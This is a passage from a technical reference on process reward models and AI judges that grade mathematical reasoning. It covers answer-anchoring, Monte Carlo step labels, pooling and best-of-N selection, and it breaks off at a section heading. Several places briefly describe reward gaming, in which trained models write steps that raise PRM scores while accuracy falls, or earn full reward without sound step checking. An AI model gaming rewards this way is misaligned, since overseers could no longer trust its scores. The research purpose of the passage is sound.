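Measuring how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning requires solutions without planted errors. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for right answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then judged the reasoning.

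| Source of the problems | Solutions | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| Art of Problem Solving, an online forum | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

About half of the right answers came with flawed reasoning. The figures imply that all 58 sound solutions reached the right answer, but so did 59 of the 88 flawed ones. A right answer therefore raised the probability of sound reasoning only from 40% to 50%. On problems like these, a judge that treats a right answer as strong evidence of sound reasoning will accept many flawed solutions.

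The annotators set a high standard, failing solutions that relied on a pattern without proving it. Such guesses made up about a third of the flaws, though clever guessing is a good strategy in a competition that marks only answers. The annotators also knew whether each answer had passed an automatic check, so if they anchored on that result, they probably missed some flaws in solutions with right answers.

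The forum problems are the best test of AI judges, because 22 of the 26 flawed solutions had right answers. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the seven judges on these problems, flagged 19 of the 26 flawed solutions and 9 of the 30 sound ones, so it must have caught at least 15 of the 22 flawed solutions with right answers. QwQ-32B, which had written some of the solutions, flagged only 7 of the flawed ones and 4 of the sound ones. Balanced accuracy was about 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57% for QwQ-32B.

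The prompt may have encouraged leniency, since it told judges to explain "how the proof correctly solves the problem". Guo and colleagues tried two changes and scored the results out of 100, combining the share of flawed solutions a judge catches with the share of its objections that are right. Over the whole dataset, which also includes proofs, adding a list of error types raised QwQ-32B's score from 53 to 67, and also having it check one step at a time raised the score to 74. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the list raised the score from 76 to 83, and checking step by step added less than a point. The judges could still see the later steps while checking each one, so this did not test the effect of hiding the answer.

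Similar failures occur outside mathematics. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, studied language models that look for security flaws in software. In one example, a program releases memory and then tries to use it. The model correctly called the program vulnerable but identified the wrong lines as the cause, because a misleading comment in the code suggested that an earlier function released the memory. The same comment misled an AI judge that reviewed the model's explanation, and the judge missed the mistake.

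Hu and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind correct verdicts as often as behind incorrect ones. When that is true, a correct verdict is not evidence of sound reasoning, and a judge that gives the verdict any weight when grading the reasoning is anchoring.

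## How the final answer enters a process reward model

A typical process reward model (PRM) scores most of a solution before the final answer appears, so the answer should affect its scores much less than an AI judge's. But correct answers can still influence the labels a PRM learns from, how users combine its scores, and the tests developers use to choose between PRMs.

### Scoring steps before the answer appears

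A discriminative PRM outputs scores rather than text. Developers typically build one from a causal language model, which processes each word using only the words before it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a special marker follows each step, and the model produces a score at each marker from the problem and the steps so far.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) expresses this property as a derivative. If rₜ is the score for step t and sₜ₊ₖ is any later step, then

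∂rₜ ÷ ∂sₜ₊ₖ = 0

Changing a later step can't affect the PRM's score for an earlier one. If someone changed the last line of Solution A from "24 − 20 = 4" to "24 − 20 = 5", the PRM would give the first three lines the same scores as before. Nothing similar prevented a changed answer from influencing the AI judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested.

This protection ends when the answer appears, usually in the last step, so the score for that step can depend on the answer. In some solutions the answer appears much earlier. The circular solution to 3x − 5 = 7, for example, starts with the claim that x must be 4.

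Some developers deliberately give up this protection. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* argues that later steps can reveal whether an earlier one was valid, as in a proof by induction. Its PRM therefore scores the steps a second time in reverse order, starting with the one that contains the answer, and takes a weighted average of each step's two scores.

The reverse pass improved results on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error. Results are usually reported as F1, the harmonic mean of how often the grader finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a sound one. For one small model, average F1 rose from 24.6 to 30.2. That average includes flawed solutions with right final answers and flawed solutions with wrong ones, so the PRM may have improved partly by detecting wrong answers.

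### What human labellers knew

In 2023, OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., *Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution. The researchers thought the answer could help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings, but worried that a full solution would bias them towards one method.

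The labellers were therefore in much the same position as an examiner with a mark scheme. They also usually knew that the solution was wrong, because the researchers mainly chose solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM. Only about 14% of the solutions had right answers.

Labellers, like examiners, have more reason to keep looking for a mistake when the final answer is wrong than when it is right. Anchoring is therefore most likely to distort the labels for solutions like C, which are probably rare in PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues compared the labellers' labels with the researchers' own, but they collected none from people who hadn't seen the answer, so we can't tell how much the answer swayed the labellers.

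Uesato and colleagues had shown their annotators even more information, including a full reference solution. They counted a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The second condition makes the label depend partly on the result, although a false statement counts as a mistake regardless of the result.

They also had only 1,560 labelled solutions, so they started training their PRM from the weights of an outcome reward model. The PRM had therefore already learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right before it was trained on any human step labels.

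A PRM doesn't directly reproduce labellers' anchoring on the final answer, because it scores each step without access to later steps. Suppose labellers accept a doubtful step 80% of the time when the final answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, and half the solutions with that step end in a right answer. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to score the step at about 0.6, whichever answer follows. The labellers' anchoring would become a general bias toward steps that tend to lead to right answers. The PRM could learn to respond to the answer itself only at the last step.

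### Monte Carlo labels

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed an automatic substitute. A language model writes N continuations from a given step, and a program checks how many reach the reference answer a*. If continuation j ends in the answer aⱼ, the "soft" label for the step is

y = (number of continuations with aⱼ = a*) ÷ N

The "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on hard labels.

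The method defines a good step as one that can lead to the right answer, which is different from being correct. The table gives three invented results with eight continuations.

| Step | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, but most continuations recover | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sound, but the problem is too hard for the model to finish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solution C's "12 ÷ 3 = 4, so 4 are doing homework" | 8 | 1 | 1 |

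A continuation can recover from a false step by correcting it, or by making a second mistake that cancels the first, as Student D did in the stone problem. Solution C needs no recovery, because once it has reached 4 by bad reasoning, a continuation only has to repeat the number. The method is therefore most misleading for flaws that don't change the final answer.

The final answer affects these labels differently from how it affects human marking. An early step's label depends on the answers that the continuations reach, not on the solution's own final answer, so a solution that ends in a wrong answer can still have high labels for its early steps. This difference disappears by the last step, where nothing is left to continue and the label depends only on whether the solution's answer is right.

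A Monte Carlo label is also a reasonable estimate of the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. Li and colleagues define the score they want this way, and it is useful for deciding which half-finished solution to continue. The label becomes a form of answer-anchoring when people read it as a judgement of whether the step is correct.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, draw the same distinction. They call a model that predicts eventual success a value model, and reserve "PRM" for one that judges the current step. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains a single model with separate outputs for judging the current step and predicting eventual success.

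### What the choice of labels changes

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained PRMs on labels from different sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, in which the PRM picks one of eight sampled solutions and a program checks that solution's final answer.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
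| Monte Carlo, from Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, their own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The comparison between the AI judge's labels and the Monte Carlo labels is the most controlled, because both cover the same problems and solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was about 6 points better at finding errors than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels. PRM800K's human labels cover different problems and solutions, so the labels may not explain all of its lead. Still, the PRM trained on PRM800K was the best at finding errors and used the least data, even though the labellers had seen the answers.

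Zhang and colleagues then tried consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the AI judge agree on where the first error is. The filter kept only about 40% of the data, but the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

Filtering removes labels on which the two methods disagree, so it won't catch a flaw that both miss, and a right answer can make both miss it. In Solution C, the continuations reach 4, and a judge that has confirmed 4 may accept the flawed line. Filtering probably still helped overall, since the final PRMs that Zhang and colleagues built with it caught more flawed solutions with right answers than the other open PRMs they tested.

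They also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring only one worked best, and results got worse as the threshold rose. A likely reason is that a stricter rule rejects too many sound steps on hard problems. But the most lenient rule also gives full credit to the false step from which six continuations recovered.

### From step scores to one number

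To choose between whole solutions, users have to combine each solution's step scores into one score, which researchers call pooling. They can take the lowest score, multiply the scores, average them or use only the last one. The table applies each method to invented scores for Solutions B and C, with C's final answer treated as a separate step.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average | Last step |
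|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: sound method, slip in the last line | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| C: flawed middle step, right answer | 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Here the PRM detects C's flaw, scoring the flawed line at only 0.40. The minimum and the product both reflect that low score, but last-step pooling ignores it and gives C a score of 0.90. Averaging dilutes a single bad step among good ones, especially in longer solutions.

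Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to score a whole solution. The product is the probability that every step is correct, if each score is the chance that its step is correct given the steps before it. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions. Using the minimum step score instead made little difference for their PRM, which picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Wang and colleagues used the minimum, and Li and colleagues mainly used the average.

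Zhang and colleagues found that the best way to use a PRM's step scores to pick right answers depends on the labels it was trained on. The last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but the minimum and the product of the step scores worked better for those trained on human or AI-judge labels. The researchers explain that each Monte Carlo score already estimates the chance of eventual success, so multiplying the scores makes little sense, while the last score reflects the whole solution.

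The model computes that last score with the answer in its input and has learned to predict whether the answer is right, so a PRM used this way is in effect an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues say this departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

Using the lowest step score as the solution's score doesn't always avoid the problem. In four open PRMs, including one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In those cases, the solution's score depends on the step that normally states the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning PRMs to do well at best-of-N selection, the general form of the best-of-8 test. The training labels may be another cause. If a solution ends in a wrong answer, its chance of success falls to zero by the last step, so a PRM that predicts success should give its lowest score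 there, even if the mistake came much earlier.

### Choosing a PRM by its answers

Best-of-N selection credits a PRM for picking a solution with the right answer, even if the reasoning is flawed. Suppose only one of eight sampled solutions, Solution C, has the right answer. A PRM succeeds on this problem if it overlooks the flaw in C and picks it, but fails if it marks C down and picks another solution.

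This could mislead a developer choosing between PRMs trained on different labels. Based on best-of-8 accuracy, the developer would choose the PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo samples (65.9%) over the one trained on human labels (64.9%), even though that PRM is 16 points worse on ProcessBench. But the one-point gap is small, and taking the most common of the eight answers beat all four PRMs, with 66.2%, so the test may be weak evidence about these PRMs either way.

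On hard problems, a right answer is probably least reliable as a sign of sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions that reached the right answer, and found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. They recommend testing PRMs on finding errors as well as on picking answers.

### PRMs that write before they score

Many generative PRMs write a critique before they score a step. Whether they can see the final answer before scoring depends on what the developer gives them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the PRM writes no critique and only predicts a special token meaning "no error" from the question and the steps so far. Like a discriminative PRM, it can't read ahead.

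*GenPRM* (2025) writes out reasoning and code for a step, runs the code, and then uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the general form as a score based on the critique and the step history. If the history stops at the current step, it does not yet include the solution's final answer. But a PRM that can write a long critique may work out its own answer there. It could then excuse a flaw once the solution reaches that answer, as many of Sun and colleagues' judges did.

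Other systems, such as the verifier in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), receive the problem and the complete solution before judging each step. The final answer is therefore as visible to them as it is to any AI judge, and the main difference from an ordinary judge is that they give a verdict for every step.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the final answer also enters during training. The model reads the full solution, writes out its thinking, labels every step, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only that last prediction. The paper argues that this reward will favour careful checking of the steps when a correct prediction depends on tracking which steps are valid.

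That argument seems reasonable for problems whose answers are hard to check independently, but in the class problem the model can easily calculate the answer, 4, itself. If the outcome label comes from an answer check, the model gets the full reward on Solution C by predicting "correct", however it labels the individual steps.

### Step labels in 2026

Many methods newer than PRM800K and Math-Shepherd still start from right answers. Yang and colleagues, in their August 2026 survey, describe Monte Carlo labelling alongside PRIME, a method that needs no separate step labels. PRIME is an "implicit" PRM, which, as Liu and colleagues explain, compares a model before and after training on labels for whole solutions. A step gets a high reward if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the original model did. Yang and colleagues observe that such methods add detail "without changing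 where the target ultimately originates".

Several 2026 papers try to reduce the noise in Monte Carlo labels. If a step's true success rate is 75%, exactly six of eight continuations will succeed only about 31% of the time, so a second sample may well produce a different label. Li and colleagues therefore train their PRM to predict a range of plausible success rates, using 16 continuations per step. This improved average best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over standard PRMs. The range better reflects the uncertainty in the estimate, but a false step that usually leads to the right answer would still get a high score.

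Sampling more continuations doesn't solve that problem either. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that Monte Carlo labels differed significantly from human labels regardless of how capable the model was or how many continuations it wrote. The paper's method has the PRM correct the labels during training, based on its own confidence. *FunPRM* (2026), which scores computer code, also refines its initial Monte Carlo labels.

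Other methods change what they measure but keep the right answer as the target:

- *StepWiser* (2025) compares the success of continuations from before and after a chunk of reasoning. This should be fairer to sound steps on hard problems, since success was already unlikely before the step.
- *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how far a step shifts a model's belief towards the right answer and away from a wrong one. It cuts the time and computing cost of labelling by more than 80%. But the line "12 ÷ 3 = 4" in Solution C would presumably shift belief towards 4 very strongly.

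Labels can also come from checking the steps directly. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the programs Z3 and Isabelle to check whether steps are logically valid. This should catch Solution C if the steps are translated faithfully into formal language. *RelPRM* (2026), a PRM for questions about images, trains on labels that a program has verified. Its input includes neither later steps nor the program's answers.

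Using human labels may also be more practical than it once seemed. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a generative PRM trained on as few as 8,000 step labels outperformed discriminative PRMs trained on far more labels.

AI-written labels are another option, but they seem least reliable for reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the model QwQ-32B to label steps in answering questions with a search tool. On 50 solutions, QwQ-32B's labels matched the researchers' own 84% of the time. In a separate check against a stronger model, agreement beyond chance (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that check, and the labeller had to decide whether each one added useful information, which is partly subjective.

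Labellers don't necessarily need the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues had a model check each step several times and combined the verdicts. PRMs trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for PRMs trained with reference answers. But the checking model could still see the solution's own answer and may often have known whether it was right.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses neither step labels nor answer checks. The method places a plus or minus sign after each step and reads off the probability an ordinary language model gives each sign. Suppose the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95 after the three steps of Solution C. The chance that the first error is in the second step is then 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, and the chance that there is no error is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 0.26. Training makes the PRM favour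 the more plausible positions for the first error.

If someone changed C's final answer to 5, the probability of a plus after the last step might fall to 0.05. The chance of no error would then drop to about 0.01, and the chance that the first error is in the last step would rise to about 0.26. The chance that the first error is in the second step would stay at 0.63, because the model scores that step before it reaches the answer.

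In practice, the separation is incomplete. Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions in one sequence so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples. If the solutions are to the same problem, the final answers in the earlier ones could influence the later scores. The new PRM never sees the PRM800K labels, but its training solutions come from that dataset, for which Lightman and colleagues mostly selected solutions with wrong answers.

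The resulting PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error than the same language model used as a judge, and it was competitive with PRMs trained on human labels at best-of-8 selection. Developers can thus build a useful PRM without checking any answers during training. Such a PRM may still miss the error in Solution C, because it learns from a language model's ratings of each step, and that model may rate "12 ÷ 3 = 4" as correct.

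## How trained process reward models score flawed steps that reach right answers

Sun and colleagues also tested trained PRMs on the solutions they had given to people and reasoning models. Like most of the reasoning models, the PRMs missed far more flaws when the final answer was right. But the right answers themselves probably explain little of this difference, at least for PRMs that score each step without access to later steps.

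### Three PRMs and a fourth grader

Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in two sizes (7 and 72 billion parameters), GenPRM-7B, and Jev, a grader that isn't a PRM. The two Qwen models score each step, and Sun and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. GenPRM instead writes a check of each paragraph and then a verdict. Jev reads the whole solution and estimates how likely each rubric mark from 0 to 3 is, and a solution counted as rejected if the resulting average rounded to less than 3.

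| Solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Range across all four graders |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, wrong answer: caught | 93.8% | 69.5–93.8% |
| Flawed, right answer: caught | 67.8% | 41.6–67.8% |
| Sound: passed | 79.3% | 79.3–89.8% |
| Circular reasoning, right answer: caught | 91% | 74–91% |
| Missing steps, right answer: caught | 49% | 18–49% |

The ranges include Jev, so their lower ends may not come from a PRM. The 7B Qwen model, the strictest of the four, caught more flaws than the others but also rejected more sound solutions. Its balanced accuracy on solutions with right answers was about 74%, roughly the same as GPT 5's and DeepSeek R1's.

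The totals imply that the 7B model caught about 65% of the remaining flaws, which were missing premises and shuffled steps. It rejected 49% of solutions with missing steps and 21% of sound solutions. Sun and colleagues describe the 49% as chance level, but a model that couldn't detect missing steps at all should have rejected only about 21% of those solutions. The grader that caught only 18% of missing steps may have been no better than chance.

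### Scores that fall before the answer appears

The 7B model's gap between wrong and right answers is 26 points. If the answer caused this gap, the scores should diverge when the answer appears, usually at the end. Sun and colleagues tracked the PRM's lowest score so far at each point in a solution. For flawed solutions with wrong answers, the average of this lowest score fell below 0.5 before the midpoint.

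A PRM that can't read ahead can't have lowered those scores because of an answer on the last line. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether a version of the same 7B model reads ahead. When they changed the later text, the earlier scores stayed the same up to numerical precision.

The rejection rule also prevents a right answer from reversing a rejection once an earlier step has scored below 0.5, because the lowest score so far can only stay level or fall. In the flawed solutions that the PRM missed, the average score stayed above 0.8 to the end, so the PRM had mostly given the flawed steps passing scores before it reached the answer.

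The kind of flaw is therefore more likely to explain most of the difference, because the solutions with wrong answers contain outright mistakes, while those with right answers mostly contain gaps, scrambled lines or invented premises.

This argument is incomplete because averages can hide solutions that the PRM rejected only at the last line, and a few solutions state the answer early. Jake's scrambled solution, for example, reaches 19 in its second line. The argument also doesn't cover Jev, which sees the answer before it grades anything, and GenPRM could work out the answer while writing its checks. A direct test would raise only the final answer by one, as Sun and colleagues did with four language models, and count how many of each PRM's verdicts change.

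### Flaws that models make on their own

A fairer comparison would use flaws that arise in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024) allows this because the mistakes in its solutions are ones that language models made on their own. Half of the solutions reach right answers. Among those, the share with a flawed step rises from 3.5% on grade-school problems (GSM8K) to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

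Zhang and colleagues, who built the two Qwen PRMs, published results for all flawed solutions and separately for those with right answers. The table shows how often each PRM located the first error. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the two published sets, and the table omits GSM8K because only seven of its flawed solutions have right answers.

| PRM and its training labels | MATH: right answer, wrong answer | OlympiadBench: right, wrong | Omni-MATH: right, wrong |
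|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Monte Carlo labels from Math-Shepherd | 10%, 21% | 4%, 8% | 1%, 5% |
| 7B, human labels from PRM800K | 50%, 48% | 32%, 37% | 28%, 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, filtered labels | 68%, 68% | 48%, 58% | 56%, 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, filtered labels | 77%, 74% | 63%, 70% | 64%, 65% |

For the two PRMs Sun and colleagues tested, the gap almost disappears, except on OlympiadBench. Naturally occurring flaws in solutions with right answers may still differ from those in solutions with wrong answers, and locating an error is harder than rejecting a solution. But if a right answer strongly swayed these PRMs, the gap here should be larger and more consistent.

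The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels is the exception. It located errors in solutions with right answers less than half as often as in solutions with wrong answers. It started from the same model as the PRM trained on human labels, so the difference must come from the training data, though the two datasets differ in their solutions as well as their labels. The original Math-Shepherd PRM, built on another model, shows a smaller gap on MATH (13% against 19%) and almost none on Omni-MATH.

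The 7B and 72B Qwen models have average F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, and PRMs have not improved much on these scores. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall in its comparison, although the paper's own method did better on MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini, an AI judge that could see each solution's final answer, outperformed both Qwen models with a score of 87.9 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

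### Neglected context or inherited labels

Sun and colleagues offer two conjectures about why PRMs miss these flaws. The first is that PRMs give too little weight to what came before a step. In Henry's bike trip, "he rode 25 miles between stops" is true, but the solution never subtracts the 15 miles, which is the step needed to justify that statement. A PRM that mostly checks whether each line is reasonable by itself would accept it.

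The second explanation is that the PRMs learn the bias from Monte Carlo labels, which score a flawed step highly if continuations from it still reach the right answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that strong models recover especially easily from missing or misplaced steps.

Researchers could test these two explanations by training two PRMs on the same solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and one with labels from people who checked whether each step followed from the earlier ones. They would then have both PRMs score pairs of solutions containing the same step, once with its premises and once without them. Only the Monte Carlo PRM should score the step equally in both solutions if its labels are the cause, whereas both PRMs should do so if PRMs neglect context whatever their labels.

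Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Monte Carlo and AI-judge labels comes close to a controlled test, since both sets of labels cover the same solutions. On flawed solutions with right answers, the judge-labelled PRM ranked ahead of the Monte Carlo one, and the PRMs' overall order was the reverse of their order on best-of-8 selection. This supports the second conjecture, but the comparison didn't test missing or scrambled steps separately.

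Inherited labels are a less convincing explanation for the Qwen PRMs in Sun and colleagues' test, because consensus filtering should have removed many of the bad labels. Neglect of context seems more likely. The training solutions also came from language models, which presumably rarely scramble their own steps, so these PRMs may have had few chances to learn that scrambling is a fault.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* addresses inherited labels by prompting a language model to judge whether a step is correct, even if the later reasoning reaches the right answer. But the prompt includes that later reasoning, so the model can also see the answer.

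### General leniency

A PRM might also miss these flaws because it scores steps too generously, whatever the final answer. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace this to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are positive, even though most of the solutions are wrong, because a wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake.

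A PRM that learned only this proportion would score every step 0.731 and pass them all. A step scores below 0.5 only if the evidence in it favours an error by more than 2.7 to 1. This is sensible if new steps resemble the training steps, but it makes subtle errors easy to miss.

*PRMBench* (2025) tests graders on individual steps in three categories: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Agrawal and colleagues report how often several graders recognised the benchmark's correct and wrong steps.

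| Grader | Correct steps recognised | Wrong steps recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% | 63% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% | 58% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% | 67% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% | 71% |

The Qwen PRM is very lenient here, but GenPRM is harsh and has almost the same balanced accuracy. So not all PRMs are lenient, and leniency depends partly on where developers set the cut-off. The explanation from PRM800K also applies only indirectly to the Qwen PRM, because its developers trained it mainly on their own labels.

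Leniency alone can't explain Sun and colleagues' 26-point gap, because the same PRM caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. For leniency to explain the gap, the PRM would have to accept incomplete arguments but not false calculations.

The results for circular reasoning also suggest that scores depend on the flaw. Of Sun and colleagues' flawed solutions, the PRMs most easily caught the circular ones, which were pompously worded. But on PRMBench, circular logic is one of the 7B model's weakest categories, where it scores 55.0 against 65.5 overall. The PRM may recognise empty prose more easily than circular arguments.

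Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM to score a correct step above a wrong one that follows the same earlier steps. Many of the wrong steps are later steps from the same solution, moved earlier. For example, a line giving the root of a quadratic equation may be true, but it is a bad next step if the solution hasn't derived it yet. These wrong steps resemble the missing and shuffled steps in Sun and colleagues' dataset, and they force the PRM to score each step based on the steps before it.

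PRISM cut the share of flawed steps that the 7B model accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The model's score for circular logic rose from 55.0 to 66.0, while its overall score rose only from 65.5 to 68.0, which fits the conjecture about neglected context.

These gains may overstate PRISM's improvement because its training pairs and PRMBench both come from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes any model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. On ProcessBench, PRISM caught more errors but rejected more sound solutions, and its average F1 was 72.3 after the last round of training, compared with 73.0 before. On that benchmark, PRISM seems to have made the PRM stricter but no better at telling sound solutions from flawed ones.

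### A ceiling on best-of-N selection

Agrawal and colleagues worry more about false acceptances than about wrongful rejections because of their effect on best-of-N selection. Suppose a share p of the samples is correct, and the grader accepts all of these plus a share a of the incorrect ones. It then picks at random from what it accepted. Correct solutions make up p of all the samples and wrongly accepted ones make up (1 − p)a, so the chance that the chosen solution is correct is

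p ÷ (p + (1 − p)a)

Sampling more solutions makes the grader more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't change the share of accepted solutions that are correct. That share is therefore a ceiling on the chance of selecting a correct solution. The 7B model accepted 32.2% of flawed solutions that had right answers. If half of the samples are correct, and a grader accepts all of those and 32.2% of the rest, the ceiling is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.161), or about 76%. Four samples already give about 75%. At 6.2%, the model's acceptance rate for flawed solutions with wrong answers, the ceiling would be 94%.

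If a grader accepts any incorrect solutions, its wrongful rejections lower the ceiling as well as slowing the search, because they remove correct solutions from the accepted pool. If the grader in the first example also rejects 20.7% of the correct solutions, as the 7B model did, the ceiling drops from 76% to 71%. Agrawal and colleagues say that wrongful rejections only slow the search, which is true only if the grader never accepts an incorrect solution.

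The 69.3% false acceptance rate from PRMBench should not be used in this formula because it applies to steps rather than whole solutions. If one low score is enough to reject a solution and the scores are independent, a solution with three wrong steps would pass only about 33% of the time at that rate (0.693³). Under the same rule and assumption, a PRM that passes 95.4% of correct steps would pass only about 79% of sound five-step solutions.

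The formula also assumes a yes-or-no verdict, but PRMs usually rank solutions by score. With many samples, the result depends on which solutions score highest, so the ceiling may be higher or lower than the formula gives.

In their practical tests, Agrawal and colleagues measured whether final answers were right, not whether the reasoning was sound. When they used PRISM instead of the original PRM to train a small model, its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K but fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on olympiad problems.

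### Step scores tied to the answer on purpose

Some researchers think PRMs give too little weight to the final answer. They worry that a model trained with PRMs may learn to write steps that earn high scores but don't help it reach the answer.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, observed this with existing PRMs, whose rewards kept rising while the trained model's accuracy fell. In their alternative, conditional reward modelling, the PRM estimates h(t), the chance that step t is the first to enter a "wrong state", from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The chance of a right answer after T steps is then

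S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards for a complete solution add up to log S. No step's reward can be above zero, so adding steps never raises the total.

Suppose the PRM gives the three steps of Solution C h values of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10, with the highest value on the flawed second line. Then S = 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 ≈ 0.34. But C reaches the right answer, so training treats it as never having entered a wrong state and pushes all three values towards zero. The PRM therefore learns to give the flawed line a low h value. This is answer-anchoring by the definition used in this reference, although it is reasonable for a model whose purpose is to predict right answers.

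Conditional reward modelling brought modest gains in choosing among one small model's solutions to MATH problems. With 32 solutions, it picked a right answer 56.6% of the time, against 55.2% for the next best method. With eight, an ordinary PRM was slightly ahead, 54.2% to 53.0%. Conditional reward modelling had a stronger result in reinforcement learning, where it performed about as well as rewards based on checking the answers.

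Rezaei Ravari and colleagues take a less drastic approach with PROGRS, which leaves the PRM as it is and changes how training uses its scores. In their example, a model had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM gave this fluent but flawed argument a score of 0.736.

PROGRS samples several solutions to a problem and rewards right answers. It then adds a bonus based on each solution's process score, but for solutions with wrong answers it first subtracts their average process score. In the example that average was 0.643, so the fluent solution's score fell to 0.093. Solutions with wrong answers can still earn different rewards, but as a group they gain nothing from the PRM.

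A small model trained this way with eight samples per problem solved 74.9% of MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Training on answers alone reached 69.7% with sixteen samples. Without the subtraction, PROGRS reached 67.8%, so using the PRM's unadjusted scores was apparently worse than training on answers alone. With a larger model, PROGRS still led on MATH-500, but one answer-only baseline beat it on the AMC, another American competition, by 66% to 57%.

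This scheme penalizes Solution B by design, since B's sound method counts only in comparison with other wrong solutions. But it does not change the process scores of solutions with right answers, so Solution A can still score higher than Solution C if the PRM detects C's flaw.

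## Rubrics and mark schemes for human and AI graders

PROGRS gives solutions with wrong answers no net credit for good steps. Examination boards usually do give credit for them. A mathematics mark scheme divides a question's marks between the working and the results, so a candidate who makes one slip can still earn most of them. This should also make markers somewhat less likely to anchor on the final answer, because the scheme lists what else to look for. How much it helps depends on how the board writes the scheme and whether markers apply it line by line.

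### Method, accuracy and follow-through marks

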